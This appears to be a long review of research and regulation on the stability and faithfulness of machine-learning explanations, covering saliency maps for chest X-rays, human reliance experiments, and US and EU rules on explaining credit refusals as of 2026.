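The paper advises caution because the measure's results disagree with how the maps look, but a map's appearance is not evidence of its faithfulness. A better reason for caution is that scattered random pixels may preserve a rough view of the whole X-ray, which would help the model more than one sharp patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered pieces, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the model's confidence in the predicted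 class or the correct one.

### When the prediction changes and the map does not

A doctor would want a map to change when the model's evidence changes. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. They made subtle changes to the images, designed to alter either the prediction or the map, and calculated

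prediction–saliency correlation = correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the map

A prediction–saliency correlation (PSC) of 1 means that larger changes in the prediction always come with proportionally larger changes in the saliency map, and 0 means no linear relationship between the two. Zhang, Chao and colleagues explain in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) that images that change the prediction test a method's sensitivity, and images that change the map test its robustness.

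On the chest X-rays, the best of seven methods reached correlations of only 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. Changes in the prediction therefore accounted for only about 6% and 1% of the variation in how much the maps changed (the squares of the correlations). The researchers chose the alterations deliberately, so ordinary noise might do less damage. But the alterations were hard to spot. Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

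Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internal workings. They lowered its AUC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps. A test that measured only how much the maps changed would have rated them very stable, even though the system's predictions had become worse. A hospital therefore needs to check that the maps change when the prediction changes and stay the same when the image changes in irrelevant ways.

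### Which network is steadier?

Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody can claim that a model has stable explanations without saying which explainer produced them. They compare this to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

The researchers took three networks already trained to classify photographs (DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and trained them to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the last layer for the first ten passes through the data, and the whole network for the next ten. They compared each network's maps after pass 8 with its maps after pass 19, when all three had an AUC above 0.99.

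Of the 3,354 test images, they used only the 2,430 that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages, so that a changed map could not simply reflect a corrected mistake. They made the maps with two related methods. LayerCAM uses the gradient at each location in the network's internal maps, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients to weight those internal maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
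|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the areas highlighted at the two stages. By this measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. DenseNet201's overlap is nearly the same with both explainers, while InceptionV3's is 17% lower under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM.

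The models rank differently in the correlation columns, which compare the full pattern of scores. ResNet50V2 comes last on overlap under both explainers but first on correlation under both. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation. This may be because broad maps overlap easily. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. Researchers therefore have to name both the measure and the explainer when they make claims about stability.

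The averages also depend on how much weight each disease gets. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but more than half of each average. Within classes, DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 swap places only for pneumonia. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02, a negligible effect by the paper's classification. DenseNet201 still leads clearly under Grad-CAM++.

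The weighting even decides which network wins on the score they propose for benchmarks:

score = average stability across explainers − variance between explainers

The overlaps in the table give InceptionV3 a score of 0.71 and DenseNet201 a score of 0.69. The paper reports 0.675 and 0.736, apparently because its scores weight every image equally.

### Does one explainer suffice?

One of the three objections Elangovan and Ting answer is that developers could choose the explainer best suited to their network and test only that one. They reply that there is no agreed method for choosing, and that hospitals mostly use Grad-CAM out of habit. However, if a hospital always shows its doctors maps from one explainer, stability under that explainer is what matters to them. Elangovan and Ting's position allows for this if the developer claims stability only under that explainer. They also want device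 makers to name the explainer in regulatory submissions, so that switching later would require new tests.

Elangovan and Ting argue that maps that shift between parts of the body undermine doctors' trust even when the diagnosis is right. They cite guidance, position papers and surveys of clinicians to support this, but their own experiment did not involve any doctors.

They partly accept the objection that different explainers measure different things and should be expected to disagree. They see this as a reason to use several, since no single explainer can then represent explanation in general. The same point weakens their suggestion that benchmarks should penalise models when explainers disagree, because the gradient and SHAP can rank an applicant's debt ratio differently and both be correct.

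DenseNet201 had an accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 97.3% for the other two networks, so it made more than twice as many errors. The paper still recommends it where explanations are critical, on the grounds that all three networks predict equally well. Few hospitals would accept the extra errors in return for more consistent maps.

The experiment also measured stability only over the course of each network's training. It did not retrain any network with a new seed or add noise to the X-rays, so its results are most relevant to a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its own patients. Even there, a changed map might be an improvement if the network has stopped relying on a shortcut. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they measured consistency, not clinical correctness.

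### Robust networks and surgeons' marks

Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser on small photographs. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) asked whether robust networks also produce maps that more closely match what surgeons look at. They took five robust networks and one ordinary network, all trained on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures in X-rays. They then attacked the networks with small, deliberate changes to the images.

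Orthopaedic surgeons marked the important points on 69 X-rays of fractures. The last two columns show the share of these points that fell within the top 15% of pixels in each map. A random map would cover about 15% of them.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points covered, integrated gradients | Points covered, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87% | 57% | 63% |
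| Swin | 97.6% | 82% | 53% | 59% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79% | 46% | 48% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 79% | 52% | 61% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69% | 25% | 40% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 11% | 26% |

The robust networks' maps covered far more of the surgeons' points than those of the ordinary network, whose integrated gradients did no better than chance. The surgeons also looked at maps for ten images and confirmed that the more robust networks focused more on the fractures.

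Najafi and colleagues say that their findings "prove" that robust models give explanations closer to clinically meaningful areas, but their design cannot isolate the effect of robustness because the networks also differ in architecture. The ordinary network was also the least accurate, so its maps might miss the fractures partly because it is worse at finding them. Among the robust networks, more robustness did not always mean better explanations, since Revisiting was slightly less robust than NIG but covered more of the marked points with both methods. A cleaner test would train the same architecture on the same X-rays, with and without adversarial examples, and compare versions with similar accuracy.

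The test set also had few distinct images. About half of the 506 test images showed fractures, but removing rotated and duplicate images left only 69. If the training set contains copies of the same X-rays, the accuracies in the table may be too high.

The study suggests that robust networks can produce more plausible maps, but it did not measure whether the maps were faithful or stayed the same after retraining. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* showed that plausible maps do not rule out a shortcut, so a hospital would still need to test for one separately.

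### Should a doctor rely on the explanation of one case?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on current methods to explain decisions about individual patients. Their paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, points out that a saliency map shows which part of an image was important to a model but not what the model found there. If the map highlights the lower lung, the model might have responded to cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart or a wire crossing the area. The doctor has to guess, and will probably choose the explanation that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

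Making the maps more stable would not resolve this objection, because a map can highlight the same patch every time and still leave unclear what the highlighting means. XRAI's results support the concern, since the maps that scored best on two measures did not change enough when the network lost everything it had learned.

Elangovan and Ting cite the paper among those that treat trustworthy explanations as a precondition for clinical adoption, although the paper warns against such a requirement. They argue against relying on accuracy alone because predictions and explanations need separate validation. This is reasonable if a hospital is going to show doctors the maps anyway, but it does not establish that the hospital should show them.

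A stronger reply is that testing can miss a shortcut if it works at every test hospital. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them could perform well wherever patients usually have a drain before the X-ray. Maps from many patients could draw attention to the drains, and the hospital could then test the model on patients without one. This use of explanations is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, because the maps are used only to choose what to test, and no patient's diagnosis depends on reading them correctly.

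## Do steadier explanations lead people to better decisions?

No published experiment seems to have varied only the stability of an explanation and measured whether people made better decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare giving people an explanation with giving them none, or consistent explanations with conflicting ones. In several of these studies, explanations made people more willing to follow a model without making them better at catching its mistakes.

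### Trust, reliance and accuracy

A study can measure how much people say they trust a model, how often they follow it, or how many of their decisions are correct, and these measures can disagree. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research showing that clinicians may report scepticism about a model's advice and still rely on it.

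Lenders and hospitals need appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overruling it when it is right.

Suppose a loan officer reviews ten applications, and the model is right about seven of them and wrong about three.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
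|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Times she follows the model | 6 | 8 |
| Follows it when it is right | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Overrules it when it is wrong | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Correct decisions | 7 | 7 |

With explanations, she trusts the model more and follows it more often, but she gains one correct decision and loses another. In general,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

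where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of those in which she follows it, and b the share of its errors that she overrules. If the model were right nine times in ten, the same change in her behaviour would raise her accuracy from 71% to 80%, even though she would be catching half as many of its errors.

A study therefore has to include wrong advice and report a and b separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, a limitation stated in the paper. In such a study, anyone who follows the model more often will look more accurate.

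### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

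Each clinician judged two patients without help, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations as well. The clinicians' accuracy without help was 73.0%.

| Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
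| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (before rounding), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who noticed this could have discounted the AI's advice, but on average the explanations did not restore their accuracy.

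Jabbour and colleagues did not measure stability, but their result limits what stability could achieve. If a model relies on bone density every time, a good explainer will highlight the bones every time. The maps would be stable and faithful, and clinicians could still follow the biased advice. Consistency might help someone who reviews hundreds of maps and sees the bones repeatedly highlighted. A clinician with one patient can't see that pattern and may read a medical reason into the highlighted area, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam feared.

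### Explanations that leave out the objectionable part

An earlier experiment showed how much trust can depend on what an explanation omits. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a deliberately unacceptable model for bail decisions. It used race and gender, which all 47 law students they surveyed wanted to exclude, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, the features the students most wanted to include.

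Then 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
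| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Such explanations are possible because other features can stand in for race and gender, as in Rudin's example of a model that explains reoffending scores. Each explanation was a fixed set of rules, so it would have read the same and given the same false impression every time it was shown.

Only about ten students saw each version. None of them decided an actual bail case, so the study measured only trust. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different views of the model, including one organised by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model.

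### Recent experiments on reliance

The pattern in the ten applications also appears in newer experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given written explanations followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They overruled 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%, but this change was not significant. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on following did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that participants could tell them apart. If we treat both changes as real, the formula gives a gain whenever the model is right more than about a third of the time.

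In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on a chatbot's correct and incorrect answers alike. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who also got an explanation were less accurate than those who didn't.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more prone to this bias. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

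The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, which is a smoothed explanation. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. No condition used an unsmoothed map, so the study cannot show whether the smoothing mattered.

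Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In the maze tasks of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake easier to see, for instance by highlighting where the proposed path went through a wall. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that showing similar past examples helped people use correct advice without worsening their decisions when the advice was wrong, while feature-based explanations only raised reliance.

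Making an explanation steadier doesn't make it easier to check. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, but a loan officer who reads "card utilisation too high" cannot check from those words whether the applicant will default.

### Conflicting reasons as a warning

In the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), 15 experts compared two models' explanations for the same student, and their trust dropped considerably when the explanations were very different. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reports that such disagreement has confused users in several studies and led some to reject the whole system.

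But lower trust can be useful. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. If a developer removed the inconsistency without correcting the answer, people would have one less reason to doubt that answer.

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) deliberately showed people conflicting explanations. They asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake, with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. Some participants saw the words that supported the model's prediction. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. Seeing the second explanation significantly reduced over-reliance, but did not significantly change accuracy. The participants who saw it also reported the least trust in the predictions.

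The researchers argue that accuracy would have fallen if participants had simply become more distrustful. That argument is fairly weak when the model is right only 60% of the time. If participants had followed it 10 percentage points less often on every review, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2 points (0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2), which is hard to detect with about 45 people per group. The second model also disagreed on all 20 reviews, so participants couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which predictions were wrong.

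In practice, disagreement between models can be more informative, because models tend to disagree on hard cases, as they did in Black and colleagues' experiments. A loan officer who saw the reasons change between models might rightly recheck the application. Changes caused by an explainer's random sampling are probably a poorer warning, since they can occur even when every model agrees about the applicant. A lender has good reason to remove that noise, but should be more careful about hiding disagreement between models.

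### Did the studies of "user trust" include users?

Some papers on robust explanations make claims about user trust without measuring it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 64,800 automated comparisons, with no human participants, for *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They altered texts with typos, deletions, reordering and paraphrases, and counted how often the most influential word changed. It changed in 47% of cases for two older language models and 12.5% for four large ones. They infer that users would trust the steadier explanations more.

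Their measure can also favor an uninformative explanation. It removes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. If a very confident model doesn't react to the loss of any single word, all the words tie, and the suggested tie-break picks the first. That could give the same "top word" before and after many edits. The paper's ethics statement does warn that a model may give consistent but misleading explanations.

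Bhusal and colleagues only asked 65 people to rate steadier maps. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by behaviour. People relied on the model more when an explanation gave a range of values that would change the outcome than when they had no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. The advantage of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Greater reliance alone does not show whether people relied on the model at the right times.

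*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) comes closest to testing stability. When a photograph is blurred, an ordinary network's map may shift to a different object, in one example from a fish to a man. The researchers trained a network to produce, for a blurred photograph, the map that an ordinary network gives for the clear original. They report that users performed better with these maps and found them more truthful and helpful. But the steadier maps also pointed to the right object more often, so users may have benefited from that accuracy rather than from the stability.

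### An experiment that would test stability

Lending would suit a direct test, because researchers already know whether past borrowers repaid. Much of the procedure can come from existing loan experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares examples, Shapley values, rules and counterfactuals on the same kind of loan request. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) has people judge an applicant before they see any advice, which shows whether the advice changed their minds. Both studies vary the form of the explanation but not its stability.

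The new experiment would need two equally accurate models, like the March and April ones, and 24 past applications on which they make the same prediction. Both models would be wrong on eight of these applications. Each loan officer would judge every application twice, some days apart, because someone who sees an application only once cannot know that the reasons given for the prediction have changed.

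| Group | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Prediction only | Prediction only |
| Steady | March reasons | March reasons |
| Unsteady | March reasons | April reasons |
| Steady but false | Shuffled reasons | The same shuffled reasons |

The predictions would be identical in all four groups. The steady and unsteady groups would both get explanations that exactly describe the model behind each prediction, so a difference between these groups could not come from differences in faithfulness. The fourth group is based on *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, in which clinicians saw recommended insulin doses with deliberately shuffled explanations. This group would show whether repetition makes false reasons convincing.

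The main results would be a and b for the second round, along with accuracy and a trust rating. The researchers should also ask participants whether they noticed a change in the reasons, because stability can hardly affect someone who does not read the explanations. Many participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent little time on them.

The number of officers a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If officers in one group overrule 40% of the model's errors and those in another overrule 50%, the study needs about 385 decisions on wrong predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With eight such cases per officer, that means about 48 officers per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 190 officers per group. Both figures are minimums, because one person's decisions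 tend to resemble each other.

If the steady group followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong, the lender would have made its model more persuasive without helping its officers judge when to follow it. If the unsteady group caught more errors, the changing reasons had alerted officers to doubtful cases, and a lender that made the reasons steadier would need another way to flag those cases.

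## What do laws and regulators ask of an explanation?

The main American and European rules on automated decisions require a lender to explain a refusal accurately, but none requires the explanation to stay the same when the lender retrains its model or reruns its explainer. Stability comes up mainly in papers by financial supervisors and medical-device researchers, who list it among several properties to check. Some of the rules have changed since 2025, so the table gives their legal status in October 2026.

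| Text | Who gets the explanation | Accuracy | Stability of explanations | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Refused applicants | Required | Not mentioned | In force |
| Consumer bureau circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 (US) | Refused applicants | Required | Not mentioned | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Bank model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 (US) | The bank's own reviewers | Interpretability measures are optional | Not mentioned | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026; not enforceable |
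| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | People subject to fully automated decisions | Required | Not mentioned | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions must be correct | Not mentioned | Postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People affected by a decision | Must be "clear and meaningful" | Not mentioned | Starting date less clear |

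### Specific reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying it. A lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. CDIA, the trade association of the US credit bureaus, quotes the regulation's Official Commentary, which requires lenders to "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

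The word "actual" makes this a requirement of faithfulness. The letter has to describe how the lender reached this decision, so a factor that predicts default among borrowers in general does not belong in it if the model never used it. The March and April letters can give different reasons and both be lawful, because each describes the model that made that month's decision. If the lender repeated the March letter in April for consistency, it would be naming the smaller contributor as the main reason.

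The lender can avoid most of this difficulty by giving both reasons. The regulation refers to "principal reasons" in the plural, and the Commentary says only that giving more than four is unlikely to help. In March, debt ratio contributed 0.8 of the applicant's 2.3 points. With an average debt ratio she would have scored 1.5 and got the loan, so debt ratio was arguably a principal reason even though it came second. The same is true of card utilisation in April. Listing both would make the letter more complete and more stable.

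Even with a single model, the law allows different answers, because the Commentary accepts more than one method of choosing reasons from a credit score. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose that under the March model, those who only just passed averaged 0.9 points for utilisation, 0.4 for debt ratio and 0.2 for late payments.

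| Feature | Her points above the average of all applicants | Her points above those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Debt ratio | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Late payments | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Card utilisation ranks highest in the first comparison and debt ratio in the second. Both comparisons describe the same refusal correctly because they answer slightly different questions.

Hwang and colleagues found that two runs of SHAP on the same model can disagree. This kind of disagreement is harder to defend because at least one of the runs has the order wrong, and the lender cannot tell from a single run whether it has put the wrong reason in the letter.

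Making the explanation more stable could also make the lender's letter unlawful. In the threshold example, SmoothGrad identified debt ratio as a reason for an applicant's score, even though her ratio added nothing to it. If the lender sent her this reason, the letter would contain a stable but inaccurate explanation of what the model did.

### Withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces these rules for many lenders. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must give applicants specific reasons, even when a black-box model makes those reasons difficult to identify.

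In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders that they may not rely on the checklist of sample reasons in the bureau's own forms when those reasons "do not accurately or specifically identify the reasons" for a refusal (CFPB, 2024; Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). The CFPB also objected, in a statement issued with the circular, to "check-the-box exercises" that fail to tell consumers accurately why they were refused. Stable reasons are therefore not enough to comply, because a lender could tick the same box for every refusal whatever the actual reason.

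Neither circular is now in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but directs the bureau not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Lenders must still give applicants their actual principal reasons, whatever kind of model they use, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves. But lenders have lost the clearest official account of how the duty applies to complex models, and they may face less pressure from the bureau to comply.

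### New guidance for banks

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that they manage their models properly. From 2011, the main US text on this was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but many papers on explainability still cite the old letter.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the letter, is looser. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary credit models, including machine-learning ones, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

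Interpretability appears once in the guidance, in the part on checking whether a model's design is sound. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the bank may find "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models more useful. The guidance contains no test of whether explanations are accurate or stable. No published threshold therefore supports Uddin and Aziz's claim that a Kendall's W of 0.99 makes SHAP rankings suitable for bank regulators.

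A bank could still use stability tests as evidence. The guidance recommends comparing alternative assumptions and methods during development, and having independent experts challenge the model. If an expert retrains the model with ten seeds and finds that the main reason for refusals keeps changing, the bank should document this as a limitation. It would have to decide for itself how much change is acceptable.

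### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When software alone refuses someone a loan, Article 22 generally allows her to request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

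The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit assessment firm's software rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong. The score and other details the firm disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

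The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a firm cannot satisfy the duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step. Its main purpose is to let her contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

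As in the US, the duty is to explain the decision that was made. If the applicant refused in March asks for an explanation in May, the lender has to explain the March model's decision, and running its explainer on the current model could give her the wrong reasons. The lender should therefore keep each retired model and the data needed to explain its decisions. A counterfactual also describes the past decision, and the ruling does not require it to hold for later models.

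*Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) advised the Court on the same case. The issues it lists include verifying the accuracy of the information and its "consistency with the rating". Consistency here means that the explanation fits the decision, which is close to faithfulness. Engineers often use the same word for stability, so a compliance report that promises "consistent explanations" should specify which meaning applies.

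Firms sometimes refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling allows closed proceedings when trade secrets prevent disclosure. An authority or court can then examine information that the applicant may not see.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a lender, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply correct and clear instructions. Where applicable, these must describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

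Under Article 86, the person affected can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions the software did not make alone, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer approved the model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

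The EU has postponed many of these duties. As The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on providers, so its starting date is less clear. Until December 2027, a refused applicant could more safely rely on the GDPR than on Article 86.

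Article 13 also requires providers to report how accurate and robust the system is. Those terms refer to its performance, so a provider could meet this part by showing that the system's predictions withstand small input changes, even if its explanations do not.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed transparency mostly through recommendations. In 2024, it published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators for devices that use machine learning. The regulators encourage makers to tell users about a device's purpose, its performance and, when available, the logic behind its output. A maker can follow these principles without showing a saliency map.

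Elangovan and Ting go further and write that recent FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk". They cite the FDA's 2025 guidance on planned changes to AI software, whose title describes the contents as recommendations, so "requires" is probably too strong. But they raise a reasonable practical concern that two cleared devices that differ only in their explainer could give doctors contradictory reasons for the same prediction. They find nothing in the guidance on how to resolve this. They suggest that regulators check after approval that hospitals still use the tested explainer.

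The most detailed proposal comes from FDA-affiliated researchers. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues set out four criteria for the explanations that a device shows. As Elangovan and Ting describe them, they are:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether explanations stay stable under small changes to the input |
| Plausibility | Whether they agree with known correct answers, where these exist |
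| Fidelity | Whether they match how the model works |
| Usefulness | Whether they affect clinicians' performance |

The average pneumonia map from Arun and colleagues' study shows why a device would need separate results for consistency, plausibility and fidelity. The map would score perfectly on consistency and fairly well on plausibility, but it would have no fidelity because it did not depend on what the classifier did.

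This framework is a research proposal, and device makers have no duty to report its four results. Its definition of consistency also covers only input stability, so a hospital that fine-tunes a device's network on its own patients would need another test to find out whether the maps had changed.

### What supervisors say about unstable explanations

Financial supervisors have discussed unstable explanations more directly. For the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed guidance from five countries and from international bodies. It found that many existing guidelines do not mention explainability explicitly but imply it through duties such as documenting a model's logic.

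They list five limits of explanation techniques: explanations can be inaccurate, small input changes can make them unstable, they may not hold for a broader population, there is no accepted measure of their correctness, and misleading ones can look plausible. A bank that fixed the instability would still have the other four problems.

Because one explanation technique may not be informative enough, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require several, suited to different readers. A model validator needs to know how the model behaves overall, while a customer may find a counterfactual more useful, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". This is sensible, but using several techniques makes disagreement between explanations more likely, since even accurate methods can rank features differently. The bank would then have to explain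 what each method measures.

They also propose letting banks use some complex models that fall slightly short of the usual standard of explainability, if those models clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones. In return, banks would accept safeguards such as human oversight and frequent "stability/repeatability testing". Because that testing concerns the model's outputs, the March and April models, which both gave the applicant 2.3 points, would pass. The testing would not detect that her main reason had changed.

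Some guidelines require banks to follow a set process whenever they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change when an AI model updates itself on new data. If monthly retraining does not count, a bank could change the reasons for thousands of refusals without formal review. A supervisor could require a review whenever reason codes shift by a large amount, even if accuracy stays the same.

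Some of the American guidance they describe is no longer in force. They cite a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, under which banks had to decide whether a model was explainable enough for its intended use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that handbook and 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

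### Does a stable explanation comply?

Stability alone cannot show that an explanation is lawful. The credit assessment firm could have sent the same sentence about "equal weighting" to every customer, and none of them would have learned why they received their score. Explanations can also change and remain lawful, as they did between the March and April letters. Lenders still have good legal reasons to care about stability, particularly in their audits.

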